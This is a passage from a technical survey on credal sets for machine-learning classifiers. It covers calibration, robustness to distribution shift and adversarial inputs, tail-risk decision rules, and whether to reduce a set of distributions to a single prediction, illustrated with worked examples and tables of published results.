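Neither of the two tests by Huang and colleagues includes a temperature-scaled base model. In the sentence-pair test, they applied temperature scaling to the large model but not to the small one. The 5-point gain is therefore the corrected small model's improvement over one with no correction or, in the other comparison, only the Laplace approximation. Temperature scaling also preserves the label, and it is simpler than building a set because it needs only one number and no search for class bounds.

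In the running example, dividing the scores by a temperature of about 1.1 gives (0.672, 0.214, 0.114), while the intersection probability is (0.672, 0.208, 0.120). The two could differ more over a whole test set, because the intersection probability has a higher equivalent temperature for confident predictions. A direct comparison would show whether this variation in temperature improves calibration.

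The comparison would not require labels. The designer could fit the small model's temperature by minimising the average KL divergence between its outputs and the large model's on the same unlabelled inputs that set the radius. Both methods would then use the same information, so any remaining advantage would come from the set.

Huang and colleagues obtained their gains with suitable values of α and the coverage target, and measured the results by ECE, which requires labels. A designer who chooses these settings the same way needs labelled examples, and could use them to fit a temperature directly. The gains would be more convincing if the designer chose both settings and fitted the temperature on the same labelled examples, then compared the methods on new inputs.

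## Do the set and its single prediction hold up when inputs shift or are attacked?

Most of the results so far come from test inputs that resemble the calibration inputs, but in practice a hospital may buy a new scanner, or someone may alter a photograph to fool the classifier. A ball with a fixed radius works poorly in both cases, because its size stays the same while its centre moves with the network's output. Sets whose size depends on the input work better under new conditions, but varying the size does not make them safe against attacks.

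### Changing the input, the data or the output

Perturbing an input means altering one photograph, for example by changing some pixels. Perturbing the data distribution means changing how often different kinds of photograph occur, as when a classifier trained mostly on daytime photographs is used at night. Perturbing the output distribution means replacing the network's prediction p with a nearby distribution q.

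A divergence ball covers only changes to the output. A tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in p, so a guarantee for every q near p does not extend to every photograph near the original. Likewise, a classifier that tolerates altered pixels may still fail on a new mix of photographs.

### A ball around the wrong centre

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Suppose an attack on the cat photograph moves the output from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The KL divergence of the clean prediction from the new centre is

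0.7 ln 7 + 0.2 ln 0.25 + 0.1 ln 1 ≈ 1.08

This is more than ten times the radius of 0.1, so the new ball excludes the clean prediction by a wide margin.

| KL ball with γ = 0.1 | Clean photograph | Attacked photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for cat | 0.485–0.887 | 0.001–0.257 |
| Interval for fox | 0.046–0.395 | 0.605–0.954 |
| Mean interval width | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Intersection probability, top class | Cat, 0.67 | Fox, 0.76 |
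| Maximum entropy, top class | Cat, 0.50 | Fox, 0.61 |
| Radius at which the top two classes tie | 0.164 | 0.407 |

Every distribution in the attacked ball ranks fox first. The attacked output is more confident, which makes the ball narrower than before, so its size does not indicate the error. None of the rules for reducing the set to one distribution can reverse the base model's ranking when the set is a ball around its output, so they only make the wrong answer somewhat less confident.

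### Recalibrating for new conditions

A shift in the data breaks the coverage guarantee because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Suppose nine in ten calibration photographs show animals by day and the rest show them at night. A ball of radius 0.1 around the model's prediction misses the reference for 5% of the daytime photographs and 55% of the night ones, which averages to the intended 10%. If half of the photographs in use are taken at night, the same ball misses 30% of the references.

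One fix weights each calibration score by the frequency of that kind of input in use divided by its frequency in the calibration set. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a daytime photograph and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night one, so each night score counts nine times as much. The radius is then the weighted 90th percentile of the scores, with a small correction for the new input's own weight. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed but the right output for each input has not.

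Statisticians developed this weighting for sets of labels and intervals of numbers. The methods described earlier for sets of distributions do not use it, but the ranking argument would also apply to them. The argument suits the phone-and-data-centre system especially well because the large model always gives the same output for the same photograph. With human votes, it would also require people to judge each photograph as they did before.

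The weights are hard to estimate for images, and they cannot help if the calibration set contains no night photographs. When the reference is a large model, the designers can use a simpler repair: run the model on a few hundred photographs from the new camera and calculate a new radius, without any human labels. Coverage of the large model's output then returns to the target, although the large model may be less accurate on the new photographs.

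Caprio and colleagues used MNIST digits to measure how badly a calibration can fail once the inputs shift. Their set contains every distribution obtained by multiplying a single network's class probabilities by factors between 1 and 1 + d and then rescaling. They chose d to make this set approximate a larger one, spanned by three networks. The error is the largest total-variation distance from any member of the larger set to the nearest member of the smaller one. With a target of 0.02, the average error was 0.023 on clean test images but 0.347 after they added random noise to the pixels.

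Even a perfect approximation would not have made the predictions accurate, because the three networks behind the larger set were right on only 48% of the noisy images, compared with 98% of the clean ones. Three Bayesian networks were still right on 90% of the noisy images. Yet the larger set separated noisy from clean images better than the Bayesian networks' set did, scoring 0.934 against 0.788, where 0.5 is chance. A set can therefore help detect that the inputs have changed even when its single prediction is unreliable.

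Caprio and colleagues prove that a set of distributions can keep its guarantee under corruptions that the designer can list in advance. The designer calibrates once for each corruption, on inputs corrupted in that way, and uses the largest resulting radius. This radius satisfies the guarantee for every corruption on the list because the error can only fall as the set grows. Their noise test used the radius calibrated on clean images, so it shows the guarantee failing but does not measure how well the repair works. They also warn that training a network on corrupted images does not extend a guarantee calibrated on clean images to corrupted ones. The repair's guarantee does not cover changes outside the list, which an attacker could choose.

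### Allowing for bounded attacks

Another family of conformal methods assumes that an attacker can change the input only by a limited amount, such as a small change to each pixel. These methods calibrate on clean inputs as usual. For a new input, they consider every clean input the attacker could have started from and keep each label that the ordinary set would include for at least one of them. The original input is among these, so the final set contains the correct label at least as often as the ordinary set does without an attack.

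This method also applies to sets of labels. For sets of distributions, a simple counterpart uses total variation distance. Suppose we know that no permitted change to the input can move the output by more than δ in this distance. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius γ + δ around the attacked output contains the ball of radius γ around the clean output, so coverage is at least as high as it was without the attack. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it needs a different argument.

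The larger ball is useful only if the network is stable. The attack on the cat photograph moved the output by a total variation of 0.6. With γ = 0.1, the radius would have to be 0.7, and the ball around the attacked output would allow any probability from 0 to 0.8 for cat and from 0.1 to 1 for fox. An ordinary network has no small, proven δ. Randomised smoothing, which averages the outputs for many noisy copies of the input, can provide one, but it takes far more computation and usually makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs.

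Caprio and colleagues prove a related result for the set spanned by several networks. If a change to the input moves each network's output by at most δ in total variation, the lower probability of every event changes by at most δ. The class with the highest lower probability therefore stays highest if it leads the next by more than 2δ. They do not show that trained networks meet the bound on output changes. At δ = 0.6, the result cannot guarantee that the top class stays the same, because the lead would have to exceed 1.2 and no lead exceeds 1.

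### Sets that grow on unfamiliar inputs

The radius of Löhr and colleagues' evidence-based ball shrinks as the number of similar training examples grows. They tested it on the blood-cell images in BloodMNIST, with 11 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity rose and accuracy fell, the mean interval width grew substantially for the evidence-based ball but barely for six earlier credal methods. Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs were similar. The earlier methods base the width on disagreement among models trained on the same data, or on shifts to one model's scores, and neither depends directly on how unusual the input is.

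They also measured how well the entropy gap separates familiar images from images of another kind. The table gives some of the results, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs in the first two columns and networks trained on images of blood cells in the last two.

| Method | CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | Breast scans (BreastMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
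| Evidence-based ball | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.983 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.773 | 0.025 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.573 | 0.043 |
| Decalibration | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.095 |
| Bayesian networks with several priors | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.001 |

On CIFAR-10, the evidence-based ball is only about a point ahead of the best ensembles, though it needs just one trained network. The difference is much larger on the medical images, where a score near 0 means that a method nearly always assigned more uncertainty to the familiar blood cells than to the breast scans.

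Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such tests check whether an image comes from a different collection, while epistemic uncertainty concerns which label is right. A classifier could be rightly sure that an image from a new collection shows a cat. Their corruption tests come closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty, because the sets grew as the labels became less reliable.

None of these tests involves a deliberate attack. An attacker who can steer the model's output can probably also steer the embedding, so that an altered photograph of a cat is embedded close to the training photographs of foxes and gets a small set of plausible predictions.

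### Guarding against the worst losses

A cautious set still has to lead to a decision. Löhr and colleagues want to limit rare, severe losses, which an average over all predictions can hide. They use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level τ, the average of the largest losses, where τ is the share counted. For 1,000 predictions and τ = 0.05, it is the average of the 50 largest losses. It can also be written as

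CVaR = min over v of [v + (average of max(loss − v, 0))/τ]

The v that gives the minimum separates the largest losses from the rest. Once v is fixed, minimising CVaR means minimising the average amount by which losses exceed v, which can be done separately for each input.

The tail-risk rule applies this to the whole credal set. For each input, it chooses the prediction a that minimises

max over q in the set of Σ qₖ max(ℓ(a, k) − v, 0)

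Here ℓ(a, k) is the loss if the correct class is k. The designer tries 100 values of v on held-out labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR. When τ is 1, v is so low that every loss counts in full. For log loss, the rule then returns the maximum-entropy member of the set, which is the minimax choice derived earlier.

When there are two classes, the loss is log loss and v is below ln 2, the rule works as follows. If every member of the set gives the top class more than half the probability, the rule gives that class the smaller of its lower probability and e^(−v). For v = 0.3, e^(−v) is 0.74. A set that runs from 0.605 to 0.954 then gives a prediction of 0.605, and one that runs from 0.90 to 0.99 gives 0.74, which is outside the set. Using the lower probability protects against not knowing the true chances, and capping it at e^(−v) protects against the large loss that follows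 when an unlikely class turns out to be correct.

Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on PathMNIST, whose clean test images already come from different patients than the training images. They compared it with two networks trained to minimise CVaR directly, and with the credal wrapper combined with the same rule. The evidence-based set with the rule had an equal or lower CVaR for log loss at every corruption severity for τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on severely corrupted ones. The advantage was smaller for the Brier score, where a single confident mistake has less effect because the score cannot exceed 2.

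A low CVaR alone doesn't show that a classifier predicts well, since predicting the uniform distribution for every image also gives a low CVaR. Löhr and colleagues included this baseline and found that very large sets push their rule's predictions towards uniform, which greatly increases average loss.

In a simulated triage task, the decision is whether to send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care, and sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20 points. The training data included only about 6 of 120 patients with an unusual form of sepsis. Compared with choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under a single network, the evidence-based set with the tail-risk rule cut the CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. The same rule with credal-wrapper sets also lowered the CVaR, but it roughly tripled the average loss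 relative to the single network because it sent almost everyone to intensive care. With 30 unusual cases in the training data, the two kinds of set performed about equally well.

The driving simulation described earlier tests scarce data rather than a shift. The car can take a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. On the short route, the car crashes in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of drives, but the expected reward is higher, at 20.4 against 14 for the detour. An agent that maximised expected reward from point estimates kept driving into the hazard. An agent that minimised CVaR from point estimates also did so when its data contained no crash. The agent that applied the tail-risk rule to credal sets never crashed, whether it had one observation of each hazardous cell or fifty.

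Even after twenty safe passes, when the upper crash probability for one cell is slightly too low, the agent avoids the short route because the upper probabilities of the three cells combine to about 25%. At that crash probability, the worst tenth of drives (τ = 0.1) would all be crashes. The agent's perfect record also depends on having plenty of data about the detour, with 1,000 safe passes through each ordinary cell. With far fewer, the detour would look risky too.

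### Ensembles trained for a shift

Training can prepare an ensemble for shifts. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model for the worst distribution in a set around the training data. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* presents CreDRO, an ensemble whose members are trained for shifts of different sizes. In each training batch, a member learns only from the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss. This approximates the worst case over all reweightings of the data that multiply an example's weight by at most 1/δ. With five members, δ is 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so in a batch of 128 the first member learns from the 64 examples with the highest loss and the last learns from all of them. The members' outputs define a box, as in the credal wrapper.

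With 20 members trained on CIFAR-10, CreDRO scored 0.925 at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, and the credal wrapper around an ordinary ensemble scored 0.916. When Löhr and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten members, both scored 0.918. On blood cells, their CreDRO sets failed in the same way as the other ensembles, scoring 0.024 at detecting breast scans.

Stronger evidence comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer. The training images came from three hospitals that used one make of scanner, and the test images from two hospitals that used others. The researchers discarded the images with the widest entropy gaps first and measured accuracy on the rest. CreDRO performed best across the whole range of discard rates. The accuracy of a rival method, credal deep ensembles, fell as more images were discarded, so its uncertainty was misleading.

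CreDRO's single prediction, the plain mean of its members, was also slightly better than a standard ensemble's mean on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with 96.4% accuracy against 95.7% and an ECE of 0.0038 against 0.0051. However, reweighting training examples can only represent shifts towards situations that the training data already contain. For example, it can prepare a network for a higher share of night photographs but not for a camera absent from the training data. It also provides no coverage guarantee.

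### How much change can a prediction withstand?

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, enlarge the set until some member predicts a different class, rather than fixing its size. The size at which this happens is the robustness value of the prediction. This value measures how much error in the model the prediction could withstand, however much there actually is, whereas an uncertainty measure such as entropy estimates how much uncertainty there is. The robustness value also differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns a classifier's overall performance when someone manipulates its inputs.

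Their method applies to generative classifiers, which model the joint probability p(c, f) of a class c and the features f of the input. Suppose the set contains every mixture (1 − ε)p + εr, where r is any joint distribution. If the predicted class leads its closest rival by Δ in joint probability, the worst r puts all its mass on the rival class with the observed features. The lead becomes (1 − ε)Δ − ε, which reaches 0 at

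ε = Δ/(1 + Δ)

The robustness value depends on how common the features are. Suppose two inputs both have class probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the first has features with probability 0.1 and the second has features with probability 0.001. The leads are 0.05 and 0.0005, so the robustness values are about 0.048 and 0.0005, while entropy is 0.80 for both. The robustness value can therefore separate a familiar but ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

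*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the method to total-variation and chi-squared balls. For naive Bayes, it puts a ball around each of the model's component distributions. In the worst case, every observed feature becomes less probable under the predicted class and more probable under the rival. A one-dimensional search then finds the ball size at which the predicted class loses its lead. Predictions with higher robustness values tended to be correct more often, and the new balls were competitive with contamination and with uncertainty measures.

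In Detavernier and De Bock's first experiments, which used artificial data, robustness values kept working when the training set was small or came from a shifted distribution, while uncertainty measures got worse. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), they compared the two on real benchmark datasets without a deliberate shift, and neither type was clearly better overall. They scored each measure by the average accuracy on the remaining predictions as the least reliable ones were discarded. On a set of heart scans, entropy, an uncertainty measure, scored 0.946 and the robustness value for naive Bayes scored 0.892. On students' results in Portuguese, the scores were 0.890 and 0.928. Ranking predictions by a weighted average of their uncertainty and robustness rankings was usually best or close to it.

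An ordinary neural network has no joint distribution over classes and features to perturb, only its output p. The robustness value of a KL ball around p is the radius at which the top two classes tie. For the cat photograph, this value rises from 0.164 before the attack to 0.407 after it, so by this measure the attacked prediction would look more reliable than the correct one.

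## Should a set be reduced to one distribution at all?

With two classes, the intersection probability, the uniform mean and the maximum-entropy rule all turn the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 into (0.5, 0.5), the same result they give for a set that contains only (0.5, 0.5). The reduced prediction therefore doesn't distinguish a fair coin from near-total ignorance, although the two can call for different actions.

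### What the reduced distribution leaves out

Suppose the phone must classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The phone can give up 0.1 points to query the larger model, which we assume returns the true chance of a cat.

If the chance is known to be 0.5, querying the large model lowers the phone's expected score from 0.5 to 0.4, because the phone would still be right half the time and the query deducts 0.1. If the chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the large model might give it as 0.9, and the phone's expected score would then be 0.8. Querying always leaves the phone 0.1 below what it would score if the chance were known from the start, while guessing at random can leave it 0.4 below. A designer who wants to limit regret would therefore have the phone query the large model in the second case but not in the first.

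The difference disappears if asking reveals the animal itself, for example when someone walks over and looks, because that information is worth 0.5 points in both cases. The width of the set matters when the phone can get information about the chances, such as a larger model's output or more training data.

### Rules that use the whole set

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several decision rules on one example, in which a person must choose one of six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The last two columns show each bet's lowest and highest expected gain over that range of probabilities.

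| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Reducing the set to a single distribution first leads to choosing bet 3. The intersection probability of heads is 0.49 and the maximum-entropy probability is 0.5, and bet 3 has the highest expected gain under both, about 2.5.

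Γ-maximin, where Γ is the credal set, chooses the bet whose lowest expected gain over the set is highest. This is bet 5, which pays 2.35 whatever happens.

E-admissibility, the rule Levi favoured, keeps every bet that is best under at least one member of the set. Bet 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is above 2/3. The rule therefore keeps bets 1, 2 and 3.

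Maximality drops a bet only if some other bet has a higher expected gain under every member of the set. Under every member, bet 4 has a lower expected gain than bet 5, and bet 6 has an expected gain at least 0.02 lower than bet 1. Maximality keeps bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.

All three rules agree with ordinary expected utility when the set is a single point, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. With a larger set, each has a weakness. Γ-maximin picks one bet however little the person knows. Even if the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, it would pick bet 5, while E-admissibility would add bet 6 to its list. In the photograph example, Γ-maximin would never pay to ask, because asking earns only 0.4 if the chance turns out to be 0.5. The tail-risk rule described earlier also uses the worst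 member of the set, though it counts only large losses.

Maximality can keep a bet that nobody should take. It keeps bet 5, even though choosing bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 gives a higher expected gain, 2.4, for both heads and tails. This happens because maximality compares the listed bets only in pairs. Troffaes points out that the two rules coincide once the person may also choose at random among the bets.

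For a classifier that earns a point for each correct label, maximality is the rule of Corani and Zaffalon, which drops a class only if some other class is more likely under every distribution in the set. Suppose the set is the line between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with the classes in the order cat, fox, dog. Fox is more likely than dog at one end and more likely than cat at the other, so maximality returns all three classes. E-admissibility returns only cat and dog, because fox is never the most likely class. The two rules rarely differ when the set is a ball around one prediction. For a ball around p = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), they differ only when the radius γ is between 0.0177 and 0.0189.

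### Abstaining

A classifier can also decline to answer when its set is too large. Caprio and colleagues, in their work on ambiguous labels, suggest withholding the answer when the highest entropy in the set is too high, and reporting which kind of uncertainty is responsible. The highest entropy alone doesn't show the kind, since it is 0.69 for both the fair coin and the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. For the coin, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the interval, the lowest entropy is 0.33, and the gap of 0.37 measures the epistemic part. More evidence could help only with the interval.

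With a threshold on the width of the interval, the classifier would treat the two cases differently. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes that there is no unique single-number measure of a credal set's uncertainty. The choice of measure therefore affects which inputs the classifier declines.

How often a classifier should give a partial answer depends on the user's tolerance for imprecision. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this tolerance as a number θ between 1 and 3. A correct single label scores 1, and a correct pair scores (θ + 1)/4. The user compares the answers of two classifiers on a few examples. Suppose one gives a correct single label for 80% of them, and the other gives a correct single label for 65% and a correct pair for 20%. Both score 0.80 at θ = 2, so a user who prefers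 the second has a θ above 2. The next comparison splits the remaining range in half.

On six datasets, five rounds were enough to narrow θ to a small interval. Each round used 4 to 12 examples, for a total of 32 to 42. The user was simulated with θ fixed at 1.4, so the test does not show whether real people answer consistently.

### From a set of distributions to a set of labels

Some users need a list of labels that probably contains the right one, such as the diagnoses a doctor should consider. Caprio and colleagues use the imprecise highest density set, which is the smallest group of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. For the KL ball in the running example, the lower probability is 0.485 for "cat" and 0.743 for "cat or fox". The set is therefore "cat or fox" at δ = 0.3 and all three classes at δ = 0.1. The single distribution p would give "cat" at δ = 0.3 and "cat or fox"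 at δ = 0.1.

With conformal calibration, the credal set contains the reference distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, the reference distribution gives the label group a probability of at least 1 − δ. The group is therefore guaranteed to contain a label drawn from the reference distribution with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), which is about 0.90 if both error rates are 0.05.

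Caprio and colleagues compared these groups with an older method, which collects the most probable labels under every member of the credal set. In theory the new groups are never larger, and they were smaller in most tests on artificial data, skin conditions and three CIFAR-10H classes. The exceptions came from approximating the credal set with a grid. The paper shows the gains only as curves. Caprio and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary conformal label sets, adapted to ambiguous labels, are generally smaller than the older method's, so improving on that method does not show that credal sets give the smallest groups.

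*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the lists by including labels at random. Each class k gets an inclusion probability bₖ. The method minimises the expected number of labels, Σ bₖ, while requiring Σ bₖqₖ ≥ 1 − δ for every member q of the set. If the set has finitely many corners, it is enough to check the constraint at those corners, and the problem is a linear program.

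For the triangle from three networks and δ = 0.1, reducing the set to its mean (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives "cat or fox", with a coverage of exactly 0.90 under that mean. But if the third network's distribution, (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), is the true one, the coverage is only 0.80. The linear program always includes cat, includes fox 76% of the time and includes dog 68% of the time. Its coverage is at least 0.90 under all three networks, with an average of 2.44 labels. Without random inclusion, guaranteeing that coverage would take all three labels. But random inclusion means the same photograph can get different lists on different occasions.

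If every credal set contains the true distribution, this method's coverage guarantee holds for each input, not only on average. Because real sets often miss the true distribution, Javanmardi and colleagues also calibrate the method on held-out reference distributions, so that at least 90% of inputs get at least 90% coverage. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Source of the label set | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | Average number of labels |
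|---|---|---|
| Total-variation ball, ε = 0.1 | 97% | 6.55 |
| Ensemble's credal set, uncalibrated | 52% | 1.09 |
| Ensemble's mean, uncalibrated | 48% | 0.99 |
| Ensemble's credal set, calibrated | 90% | 1.45 |
| Ensemble's mean, calibrated | 90% | 1.40 |

After calibration, keeping the set does not shorten the label lists. Their sizes were also nearly equal for sentence pairs (2.40 and 2.39) and for medical scans (1.93 for both). The total-variation ball gives very long lists because it must first contain the whole reference distribution, which a good label list does not require.

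The set helps more when nobody has calibrated for the conditions of use. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the heaviest random noise, the uncalibrated set reached 90% coverage for 32% of inputs, compared with 25% for the mean, but it included an average of 2.11 labels, compared with 1.45. The methods calibrated on clean photographs both reached 90% coverage for 57% of inputs.

For a ball of fixed radius, a threshold on the total base probability gives the same list without any set of distributions. The lower probability of a group of classes rises with its base probability, so the smallest sufficient group always consists of the classes that p ranks highest. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the rule amounts to adding classes in that order until their base probabilities sum to at least 0.983.

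### The case for reducing

Cuzzolin argues that many situations require a single decision, while rules such as maximality can return several. Someone who must place one of the six bets gets little help from the answer "1, 2 or 3". Γ-maximin does return one bet, but Cuzzolin objects that it uses only specific bounds and ignores the rest of the representation. A single distribution also allows ordinary probability calculus, which is faster. Much existing software requires exactly one probability per class, and a hospital that ranks patients by risk needs numbers it can put in order.

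Reducing a ball of fixed radius also loses less than it seems to, because a system that stores the centre p can rebuild the ball. Any decision based on the ball can therefore be made from p, perhaps with a stricter threshold. But when sets come from several networks or from nearby training data, two inputs can have the same centre and very different widths, so reducing those sets loses information that cannot be recovered from the centre.

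### Can honest sets be rewarded?

A set of probabilities is harder to score than a single one. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives a forecaster with a single probability the best expected score for reporting it honestly. Training a classifier with such a loss uses the same incentive. For sets, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) requires an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution the forecaster considers plausible. The paper proves that a fixed score meets this requirement only if it is the same for all reports, which gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest.

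Honestly reporting a set smaller than the whole simplex cannot score strictly better than every alternative. If honesty is never penalized, a completely ignorant forecaster must do at least as well by reporting the simplex as by reporting the smaller set, and a forecaster who believes the smaller set must do at least as well by reporting that set. Both conditions hold only if the two reports have the same expected score under every distribution in the smaller set. Someone who always reports complete ignorance would then do as well as an honest expert.

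Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8, and the user pays the forecaster a share of the benefit from the resulting decision. If the user announces in advance that they will average the two ends, the forecaster can report just 0.7 and earn the same. If the user instead draws the weights at random after the report, they might act on 0.65 or 0.75. The honest interval lets the user make the best decision for every draw, while 0.7 does so only if the weights come out equal. The forecaster therefore earns strictly more by reporting the interval, provided that the user's best action changes with the probability. A user who only decides whether to take an umbrella might act the same way at 0.65 and 0.75, so the payment would be the same for both reports.

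If a designer always applies the same weighted average, the forecaster has no reason to supply a set, which favours having the forecaster reduce it to one distribution before reporting. But earlier impossibility results, reviewed by Singh and colleagues, suggest that scoring can reward false precision, so a classifier trained only for its score may learn to report sets that are too narrow. Coverage tests avoid this problem but need reference distributions. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

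### Which situations favour each side

Reducing the set to one distribution is easiest to defend when someone must act at once, the losses from errors are known, and the set is a fixed-radius ball around a stored prediction. Keeping the set is most useful when the system can ask, wait or decline, and when the set's width varies between inputs for reasons that its centre does not reflect. Keeping it also helps when more evidence is coming, because reducing early can change the final answer, as in the example of ruling out dog.

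A system can use the set to decide whether to act and reduce it to one distribution only when it must. Knowing the payoffs at that stage can change which member it should choose. For the six bets, the member that leaves the person worst off gives heads a probability of 0.4. At that probability, bets 2 and 3 tie at 2.4. The maximum-entropy member, 0.5, is the worst case for log loss but not for these bets.
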